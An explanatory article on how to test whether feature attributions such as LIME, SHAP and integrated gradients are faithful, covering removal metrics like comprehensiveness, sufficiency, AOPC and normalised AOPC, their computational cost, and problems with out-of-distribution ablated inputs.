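# Measuring whether feature attributions are faithful, and how much repeated testing it takes

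## What makes a feature attribution faithful, and why is it hard to check?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It scores or ranks each feature of the input (a word in a text, a pixel or patch in an image, a column in a table) by its importance to that prediction. In symbols, a model f turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_L) into a number f(x), usually the probability of some class, and the attribution is a list e = (e₁, …, e_L) with one score per feature. A method that produces these lists is called an explainer. People use explainers mostly to debug and audit models, because a model can be accurate on its test data for bad reasons.

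Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but their explainer, LIME, gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

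"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately flawed classifier for telling wolves from huskies. It was trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the image patches that LIME had marked as important. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

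### How explainers produce scores

Five explainers come up again and again in the literature on testing attributions.

- Gradients measure how strongly the prediction reacts to a very small change in each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such scores for every pixel of an image with a single backward pass through the network.
- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The scores sum to the difference between the predictions at the two ends of the line.
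- LIME removes random sets of features, records the prediction each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on versions close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the prediction when that feature joins a set of other features, in a weighted average over all possible sets.
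- Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, removes one feature at a time and takes the change, f(x) minus f(x without the feature), as the score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies the idea to portions of an image and *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) to words, where a negative score means that the model predicts better without the word.

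These definitions measure different kinds of dependence, so they can disagree even on a function small enough to work out by hand. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable one half. Leave-one-out gives each variable a full 1, because setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero.

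Attribution methods disagree considerably on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At least some of those rankings must be poor guides to any one notion of importance, and a user who sees only one ranking can't tell by looking at it whether it is a poor guide.

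### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. For the husky classifier, a picture with the muzzle and ears marked would be a plausible explanation of the answer "wolf", but it would not be faithful, because the classifier relied on the snow, absurd as that reason seems.

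Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

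On their account, human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Labels that people supply as the correct answer are also unsuitable, because they reflect what the model ought to do, and an explanation must account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

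Measuring whether explanations help people at their work doesn't show whether they are faithful either, because completely unfaithful explanations can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

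*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compares three heatmaps (attributions drawn as colours over the image) for a handwritten 3. The first is random. The second marks the whole digit, which does not help to distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The third marks the horizontal bar and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke, and the paper describes it as reflecting human intuition very well. That supports its plausibility but doesn't show that the network used the gap. The paper then proposes a test that does not depend on human intuition.

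Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Explaining a large model with one number per feature loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will find a counterexample to every explainer. They ask researchers to determine how faithful an explainer is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular input, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

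For a linear model, the correct attribution scores can be read from the weights. If the output is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, as Simonyan and colleagues note. A deep network's output is a highly non-linear function of its input, so no such list of weights exists. This makes its attributions hard to check. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers would not need to estimate what was important to the model if they already knew it.

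When the correct attribution isn't known, a strange explanation has at least two possible causes. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a butterfly marks the leaf it sits on. The network may really use the leaf, which often appears with butterflies, or the explainer may have failed. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this case and concluded that measuring how much of the score falls inside a box around the object is not a safe test. They found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up faults in the model, faults in the explainer and side effects of altering the input. They therefore derived an explainer from formal requirements. For example, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature but get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. Such requirements narrow the choice of explainer, but they don't establish how well its scores describe a given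 network on a given input.

Many other researchers have tried to measure faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, collected 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. It reports that the field still lacks standard protocols and agreement on which metrics are appropriate.

In some artificial settings, the correct attribution is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Other researchers plant a false clue in the training data and check whether explainers find it. These are fair tests of an explainer on those models, but the results may not carry over to other models. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) observe in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked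 Language Models* that such experiments have led to the conclusion that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so an explainer that passes on a ten-feature classifier may fail on the network someone wants to explain.

### Removal as a substitute

Most tests of feature attributions therefore rely on the principle that removing important features should change the prediction more than removing random ones, which testers can check without knowing the correct attribution. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes.

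The comparison with random removal is essential because almost any damage to an input has some effect. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, deleted words one by one from film-review sentences and tracked a sentiment classifier's output. Averaged over all the steps from the full sentence to the empty one, the prediction fell by 0.218 when the order was random, 0.327 when gradients set the order, and 0.682 when LIME did. This average is called comprehensiveness. Its companion score, sufficiency, starts from an empty sentence and adds the top-ranked words back. Random deletion achieves most of the 0.327 drop, which might look respectable without that comparison.

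The principle assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. They note that much of the literature relies on this assumption, but they decline to endorse it. When features overlap or combine, as in the min function above, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still present.

An ablated input is one with some of its original features removed or replaced. The replacement function is the rule for what goes in their place. Words can be deleted, but removing pixels from an image leaves a hole in the grid that something has to fill. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey patches, and Hooker and colleagues used the average colour. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares several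 other options for text: replacing a word with a special mask token or a vector of zeros, hiding it from the network's attention mechanism, or averaging the predictions over words that might have appeared there.

What the test measures depends partly on the replacement function. Hase and colleagues argue that a feature is important only by comparison with another input in which it is missing, and the replacement function determines that input. In a table of medical data, for instance, one could fill in a missing body weight with a value from any patient, or only from patients of the same height. Sarpong and Commey note that these two methods agree only if the features are statistically independent, which height and weight are not.

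LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out also create ablated inputs to compute their scores. The choice of replacement therefore affects both the explanation and the test, and an explainer may do well partly because both use the same replacement rule.

### Four kinds of repeated work

The natural unit for measuring this computation is the forward pass, one run of the model on one input. A prediction takes one. Leave-one-out on a sentence of 20 words takes 21, one for the intact sentence and one for each missing word. Exact Shapley values for the same sentence would need all 2²⁰ subsets of words, about a million, so SHAP relies on approximations in practice. LIME takes one pass per sample, and the user sets the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one timing and 15,000 in their experiments. Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calls, each a forward pass followed by a backward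 one. Testing explanations adds four kinds of work, which differ enormously in size.

The smallest difficulty is having to run the model on many ablated inputs. A tester who removes the words of a 20-word sentence one by one, from the most to the least important, must run the model 20 times beyond the original prediction. Every other explanation of that sentence takes another 20 runs to test.

Retraining the model after each removal takes far more computation than testing without retraining. Hooker and colleagues retrained so that the network would be familiar with the altered images. They had to compute attributions for every training and test image, produce 540 modified datasets, and train five networks from scratch on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

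A tester may also recompute the explanation after each removal, because the ranking of the remaining features can change once the top ones are gone. In the procedure of Madsen and colleagues, the tester scores the words with the explainer, masks a fixed share of the top-ranked ones, and repeats both steps on the remaining words until all are masked. With steps of 10%, this takes ten explanations per input instead of one. For LIME with 5,000 samples per explanation, that means 50,000 forward passes instead of 5,000.

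The remaining kind of work is searching many candidate explanations for the one with the best test score. Sentences in Zhou and Shah's data averaged 19 words. The words in a sentence of that length can be ranked in 19! ways, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and each ranking has its own series of ablated inputs. Zhou and Shah therefore built rankings word by word and kept only the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

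A method can avoid some of these computations and still need others. Hooker and colleagues retrain the model at every level of removal but compute each image's explanation only once. Madsen and colleagues fine-tune a model once to handle masked words, so they don't have to retrain it at each step, but they still recompute the explanation at every step and run the model on every masked input. Zhou and Shah neither retrain the model nor recompute explanations, but their search requires forward passes.

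## How do the standard removal tests work, and what do they cost?

Most removal tests use the ablated inputs produced by removing an input's L features one by one, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest. Let Rₗ be the input x without its l highest-ranked features, so R₀ is x and R_L is empty. Let Kₗ be x with only those l features kept, so K₀ is empty and K_L is x. The metrics differ mainly in which of these inputs they use and how they turn the model's outputs into a score.

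### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With one term for each step from l = 0 to l = L, the two most widely used metrics are:

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(x) − f(Rₗ)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(x) − f(Kₗ)]

Comprehensiveness is high when the prediction drops sharply after the first few removals. Sufficiency is low when a few top-ranked features are enough to restore the prediction.

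Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 0.5 for an empty text, and the words "superb", "warm" and "the" add 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The three words together get 0.9. An explanation that ranks them in that order produces these numbers:

| Step l | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after removing the top l words | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Fall from 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.275 (comprehensiveness) |
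| Prediction with only the top l words | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Gap to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 (sufficiency) |

Reversing the ranking, so that "the" comes first and "superb" last, swaps the two values, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.125 and a sufficiency of 0.275. This happens with any model, because keeping the top l features of one ranking leaves the same input as removing the top L − l features of its reverse. Over the full series, a ranking's sufficiency therefore equals the comprehensiveness of its reverse.

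In the example, the words add 0.4 in total, but no ranking can score above 0.275, because the average includes the steps before all the useful words are removed. A random ranking scores 0.2 on average over the six possible orders.

Published scores do not all use this formula. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, started with a single removal size, k. It defined comprehensiveness as the fall in the prediction when the top k words are removed, and sufficiency as the fall when only those k words are kept. It set k to the average length of the marked passages in each dataset. With k = 1, the three-word example has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.1.

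Because such a score depends on the choice of k, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged scores over five cuts, at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Their documents averaged 16 tokens in one dataset and 4,761 in another, and using percentages made the scores comparable across lengths. Using only five cuts also limited the computation, since testing every k for the longest documents would take thousands of forward passes. The cuts are crude for short texts, because 1% and 5% of a 16-token text are both less than one token. The cuts also never reach the lower half of the ranking, so the exact swap between the two metrics no longer holds.

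Papers that use the full series still differ in how they average it. Zhou and Shah divide by L + 1, as above, while some later work leaves out the step at which nothing has changed and divides by L. This raises the correct ranking's score in the three-word example from 0.275 to 0.367. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same cuts and the same divisor.

On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention weights (the weights a network places on the words as it combines them), against 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights were the most plausible of the three explanations, in that they agreed best with the passages people had marked, but they did worst on this removal test. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored 0.212, while attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random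 scores.

### The area over the perturbation curve

For images, Samek and colleagues had already used the same calculation under the name "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. If one plots the prediction against the number of regions removed, a good ranking makes the curve drop steeply and leaves a large area above it. Their formula averages over a dataset as well as over the steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × average over images of Σₗ [f(x) − f(Rₗ)]

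L is the number of removal steps, which need not cover the whole image. Samek and colleagues divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel squares and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares one at a time, covering 15.7% of the image. They filled each square with random pixel values and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

Testing one ranking method on 5,040 images, with 100 removal steps and ten repetitions, takes about five million forward passes. Samek and colleagues report that two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, and they cite this running time as a reason for not using more images.

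In this experiment, the random baseline revealed that the same classifier's gradient heatmaps scored below random rankings on photographs from SUN397 but beat them, at least over the first steps, on photographs from MIT Places. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 photographs being unlike those the classifier was trained on.

### Counting changed decisions

Two further metrics ignore the size of the change and look only at the class that the model chooses, written g(x).

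The "most important token" metric equals 1 if g(R₁) differs from g(x), and 0 otherwise. Its average over a dataset is the share of inputs for which removing the top-ranked feature alone changes the decision, and a higher share is better.

The "fraction of tokens" metric is the smallest l for which g(Rₗ) differs from g(x), divided by L. If the decision never changes, the value is 1. Lower is better, since a good ranking should need few removals to change the decision.

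The three-word example shows a weakness in both metrics. If the classifier answers "positive" whenever its output is 0.5 or more, even the empty text is positive. No removal changes the decision, so the best and worst rankings get the same scores. If the threshold is 0.7, the correct ranking changes the decision after one removal, and the reversed ranking only after all three. How useful these metrics are therefore depends on where the output for the empty input falls relative to the threshold, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

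### Comparing scores with changes in the prediction

The remaining metrics check whether scores and changes in the prediction go together. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) removed features, recorded the drops in probability and correlated them with the scores that explainers had given. In the version that Zhou and Shah use, deletion rank correlation is

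ρ([f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)], [eᵢ]), for i = 1, …, L

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Each feature is removed alone and put back before the next. Leave-one-out gets a perfect 1 automatically, because its scores are these very drops.

Insertion rank correlation goes back to the cumulative series, read from the empty input to the full one:

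ρ([f(R_L), f(R_L₋₁), …, f(R₀)], [0, 1, …, L])

The score is high if the prediction keeps rising as features are added back, regardless of the size of each rise, so both the correct and the reversed ranking of the three words get about 0.95.

All the metrics so far use only the order of the scores, apart from any ties. An explanation with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 gets the same result as one with 3, 1 and 0. Infidelity also tests their size. It treats the scores as a forecast of how much the prediction will change when the input changes, and measures the error of that forecast. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states it as follows, with the notation adapted:

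infidelity = E[(Σᵢ eᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

The vector I is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and a lower value is better. In the three-word example, each word is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so I = (1, 1, 0) removes "superb" and "warm". The scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give a predicted fall of 0.4, which matches the actual fall. The scores 3, 1 and 0 give a predicted fall of 4, so the squared error is 12.96.

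To measure infidelity, the tester must choose how to draw the random perturbations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the metric, proves that many existing explainers minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation. The tester's choice therefore partly determines which explainer scores best.

The metric catalogue of the German research centre DFKI lists a closely related test called sensitivity-n. The test removes sets of n features, adds up the attribution scores in each set, and correlates these sums with the changes in the prediction.

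### The number of forward passes

The table counts every run of the model needed to test one explanation of one input, including the run on the intact input.

| Metric | Better | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, full series | higher | L + 1 |
| Sufficiency, full series | lower | L + 1 |
| Either of these with the five percentage cuts | as above | at most 6 |
| AOPC for images, K regions and S random fillings | higher | KS + 1 |
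| Decision flip, most important token | higher | 2 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | lower | 2 to L + 1 |
| Deletion rank correlation | higher | L + 1 |
| Insertion rank correlation | higher | L + 1 |
| Infidelity, M random changes | lower | M + 1 |

The forward passes from one full removal series are enough to compute comprehensiveness, both decision-flip metrics and insertion rank correlation. Sufficiency needs a second series, which brings the total to 2L passes rather than 2L + 2 because both series include the intact input and the empty one.

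Whether explainers can share forward passes depends on the metric. Deletion rank correlation uses the same ablated inputs for every explanation, so comparing five explainers on a 20-word sentence takes 21 forward passes. Comprehensiveness takes up to 97, because each new ranking produces its own partly emptied sentences. Infidelity can also reuse its random changes for every explainer, but the number of changes, M, may have to be large for a stable average, and later work has proposed a replacement that needs less computation.

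### A comparison of six metrics in 2022

The many available metrics often disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four explanations of one model's prediction for the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranked leave-one-out's explanation first and LIME's last, while the fraction-of-tokens metric reversed those two positions.

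To decide which metrics deserve more trust, Chan and colleagues proposed a measure called diagnosticity. Take two explanations u and v of the same prediction, where u is the more faithful. Diagnosticity is the probability that the metric also prefers u:

D = P(metric prefers u over v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can guarantee that a pair meets this condition, so they built pairs that probably do. In each pair, u came from a real explainer (LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients) and v was a list of random scores. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, one based on the language model BERT and the other a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The results below are averaged over the datasets.

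| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Decision flip, most important token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

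These counts exclude the run on the intact input. Monotonicity and the correlation with single removals are similar to insertion and deletion rank correlation, but they correlate predictions with the scores themselves instead of ranks.

Choosing between the two explanations at random would score 50%. The most-important-token metric scores far lower because removing one word seldom changes the decision, so both explanations usually get 0, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues attribute the fraction-of-tokens metric's middling result to the bias described above, because decisions rarely flip when the model gives the empty input the same class as the full one.

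They recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency as both the most diagnostic metrics and among the least computationally demanding. The two metrics save a lot of computation on long texts. On IMDB film reviews, the two correlation metrics took 193 forward passes on average, while the recommended pair took five. But most of that saving comes from using only five percentage cuts. A full comprehensiveness series would take as much computation as monotonicity, and a tester could in principle compute monotonicity at a few cuts too.

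The case on diagnosticity is weaker. Monotonicity is within 3.4 points of comprehensiveness for BERT and within one point for the CNN, and it scored higher for both classifiers on SST, one of the three datasets. The estimate also rests on the assumption that a real explainer's output is nearly always more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds for each pair with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. They argue that ε is small but do not measure it, and an ε of 0.05 would exceed the gaps among the top three metrics.

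Random scores are also an easy comparison. A metric may reliably distinguish LIME from random scores and still fail to distinguish LIME from SHAP, the comparison most users care about. The study is best read as an early attempt to evaluate the metrics, with good evidence against the most-important-token metric but only moderate evidence that any one metric is best.

### Why raw scores mislead when the models differ

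Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Researchers also use comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare models, for example to claim that a new training method makes a model easier to explain faithfully. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show in *Normalized AOPC* that raw scores do not support such claims, because the lowest and highest attainable scores vary between models.

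Their argument starts with four small models. Each takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The models are small enough to try every ranking of the features and find the range of possible comprehensiveness scores (here with L as the divisor).

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
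| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The top two models are linear, so their weights are the correct attributions. Both attributions are perfectly faithful, but one scores 0.75 and the other 0.90. The scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on a single feature, and its prediction collapses as soon as that feature is removed.

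The way a model combines features can affect the score even more. If it joins a pair of features with "or", the tester has to remove both before the output changes, while with "and", removing either is enough. As a result, the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, better than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

Real models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues point out that a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

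### How the normalisation works

The remedy is to place each raw score between the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The paper's equation subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which must be a mistake, since its algorithm subtracts the lowest.) The value is 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for the worst. The correct attributions of the two linear models now both get 1.

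In the three-word example, the limits are 0.125 and 0.275. An explanation that ranks "warm" first, "superb" second and "the" last has a raw comprehensiveness of 0.225, or 0.67 after normalisation. Random rankings average 0.5 on the normalised scale, not 0, so the normalised score must still be compared with a random baseline.

Edin and colleagues find the highest and lowest possible scores in two ways. The exact version tries all L! rankings of a text's L words, which they did for texts of up to 12 words. The approximate version runs Zhou and Shah's beam search twice, once for the highest score and once for the lowest. The search builds rankings word by word, keeping B partial rankings at each step. For short texts, the two versions ranked models and explainers nearly identically.

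They then applied the normalisation to twelve publicly available language models, all small by present standards, with eight explainers and five datasets. They compared the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same.

Normalising the scores often changed the order of the models. On long Yelp reviews, the correlation between the raw and normalised rankings of models was 0.87 for comprehensiveness but 0.47 for sufficiency. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.43. The lowest correlation was 0.25, for comprehensiveness on the news dataset AG News. The order of explainers within a model was much more stable, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

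The one exception to this pattern is sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the models kept exactly the same order while the explainers' correlation was 0.86. The values for SNLI and AG News also rest on only three models each, so two models swapping places changes them a lot. The toy models prove that raw scores can mislead, but it is less clear how often those scores have led researchers to a wrong conclusion.

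Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on out-of-distribution inputs, and suggest that such comparisons may need to be redone. They recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random training seed, because small differences in the weights can shift the limits. They consider raw scores adequate for ranking explainers on a single model, but caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

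Even after normalisation, some models appeared better explained than others. With DecompX, an explainer designed for transformer networks, normalised comprehensiveness on long Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines features in ways that don't fit the explainers' assumptions, but they did not test this.

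They also expect other metrics to have similar faults. A model that relies on few features will flip its decision after fewer removals, however good the explanation. For some models, no explanation can satisfy sensitivity-n. If a model outputs 1 whenever either of two words is present, removing one word changes nothing, so each score should be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1.

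### What the normalisation costs

For a text of L words, a raw score takes about L forward passes, and the beam search with beam width B takes about BL². With B = 5 and a text of 100 words, that is 50,000 passes instead of 100. Edin and colleagues report that the search took around one minute for such a text, using a 110-million-parameter BERT model on an A100 GPU. Texts of 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts, took about ten minutes each, so a thousand of them would take about a week.

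A beam size of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets. AG News needed a beam size of 1,000 before the limits stopped changing, or about 1.4 million passes for a typical 37-word text. Its texts are not unusually long, and Edin and colleagues speculate that the models respond to groups of words that must all be removed before the prediction changes, so a narrow search misses them.

The exact version needs fewer model runs than its L! rankings suggest, if the tester stores the model's outputs. A text of 12 words has 479 million rankings, but these involve only 4,096 distinct subsets of words, and the model needs to run only once on each. The method is still impractical for long texts, because the number of subsets doubles with every added word.

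The limits depend on the model, the input and the replacement function, but not on the explanation. A tester can therefore compute them once and reuse them for every explainer, so each additional explainer only requires computing its raw score.

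## Do removal tests measure the model or its reaction to strange inputs?

Removal tests run a model on ablated inputs, but inputs like these are rare in training data made up of whole photographs or sentences. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution. Hooker and colleagues object that removal tests break a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution. If a classifier's accuracy falls after a tester greys out part of each image, the classifier may have lost information it needed, or the grey areas themselves may have caused errors.

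In one experiment, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of intact photographs from the ImageNet dataset, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53% on equally damaged test photographs. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and all but about 13 points of the original network's 76-point drop came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

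The confusion varies between explanations, which makes the problem worse. Removing the highest-scored parts of an image damages it differently when those parts are scattered than when they form a compact region, so the network's reaction to the damage can change which explainer looks best.

### What a fixed model's score depends on

Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a stronger argument. They reply that, for any one trained model, the tester clearly caused the drop by replacing some features. The model might have predicted something else if it had also been trained on ablated inputs, but it would then have been a different model.

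Their own objection is about what people take a score to mean. They borrow Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys one kind of information when people expect another. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. The training data should determine the answer, not the random seed or the model prior. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The model prior is the set of tendencies that a designer's choices give the model before it sees any data.

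They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask token, so every input becomes the same single token. The training data contains no masks, so the model's output for one must come largely from the prior and other training settings. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one outputs 0.5 for the mask and the other 0.9. Removing "superb" then lowers the prediction by 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

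The argument applies to metrics too, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency both subtract the model's output on an ablated input from its output on the full input. The seed can therefore affect a score, but Hase and colleagues leave the question of how much it usually does to future work. They propose including ablated inputs in the model's training, which they call Counterfactual Training. A related proposal, EVAL-X, trains a separate model only for evaluation.

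### Some replacements disturb a model less than others

If a removal test has to use unfamiliar inputs, the tester can still choose the replacement function that disturbs the model least. Hase and colleagues compared five for text: deleting tokens, replacing them with mask tokens, replacing them with zero vectors, hiding them from the attention mechanism, and averaging the predictions over likely words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, with ten random seeds for each combination.

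The researchers removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in every condition and varied only what replaced them. They therefore attribute differences in accuracy between replacements to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were to the model.

The mask token and the attention method did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.42 for BERT on SST-2, 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Plain deletion, the usual choice in LIME for text, was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention method for RoBERTa on SST-2. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the mask token or the attention method for models without special training.

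Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the model. Averaging over likely words replaces the removed words with real ones, some of which may point to the wrong class. The method's low accuracy could come from these misleading words rather than from strange-looking text.

Images have the same difficulty, because whatever replaces the removed pixels also has a colour. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness under the Distribution*, describe a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Setting pixels to zero turns them black, which may strengthen the evidence for a black cat when the tester meant to remove it.

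Their alternative, FUD, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and changes it step by step until it resembles a natural image. The pixels the tester wants to keep stay fixed throughout. The diffusion model might redraw the missing cat, so after the early steps FUD also uses the classifier's gradient to push the new pixels away from the class in question.

Zhu and colleagues then ran a detector of out-of-distribution inputs on the altered images. A score of 1 means the detector separates altered from ordinary photographs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. With ResNet-50, it scored 0.90 on images from the standard insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on those from FUD. FUD's images were therefore harder to tell from ordinary ones, though the detector still did better than guessing.

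FUD needs no retraining, but it takes a few seconds to generate each filled image, while setting pixels to zero is almost instant. The fill also isn't neutral, because it depends on the gradient of the classifier being tested. Zhu and colleagues expect that keeping only the unimportant pixels would therefore cause adversarial effects, in which tiny changes mislead the network, so they score explanations only by keeping the important pixels.

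### Comparing with equally damaged random baselines

A tester can also accept the strange inputs and damage the random baseline in exactly the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [f(kept tokens) − f(empty text)] / [f(x) − f(empty text)]

In their example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. It gives 0.72 for the two top-ranked words alone and 0.50 for an empty text, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, and chance would give 50%.

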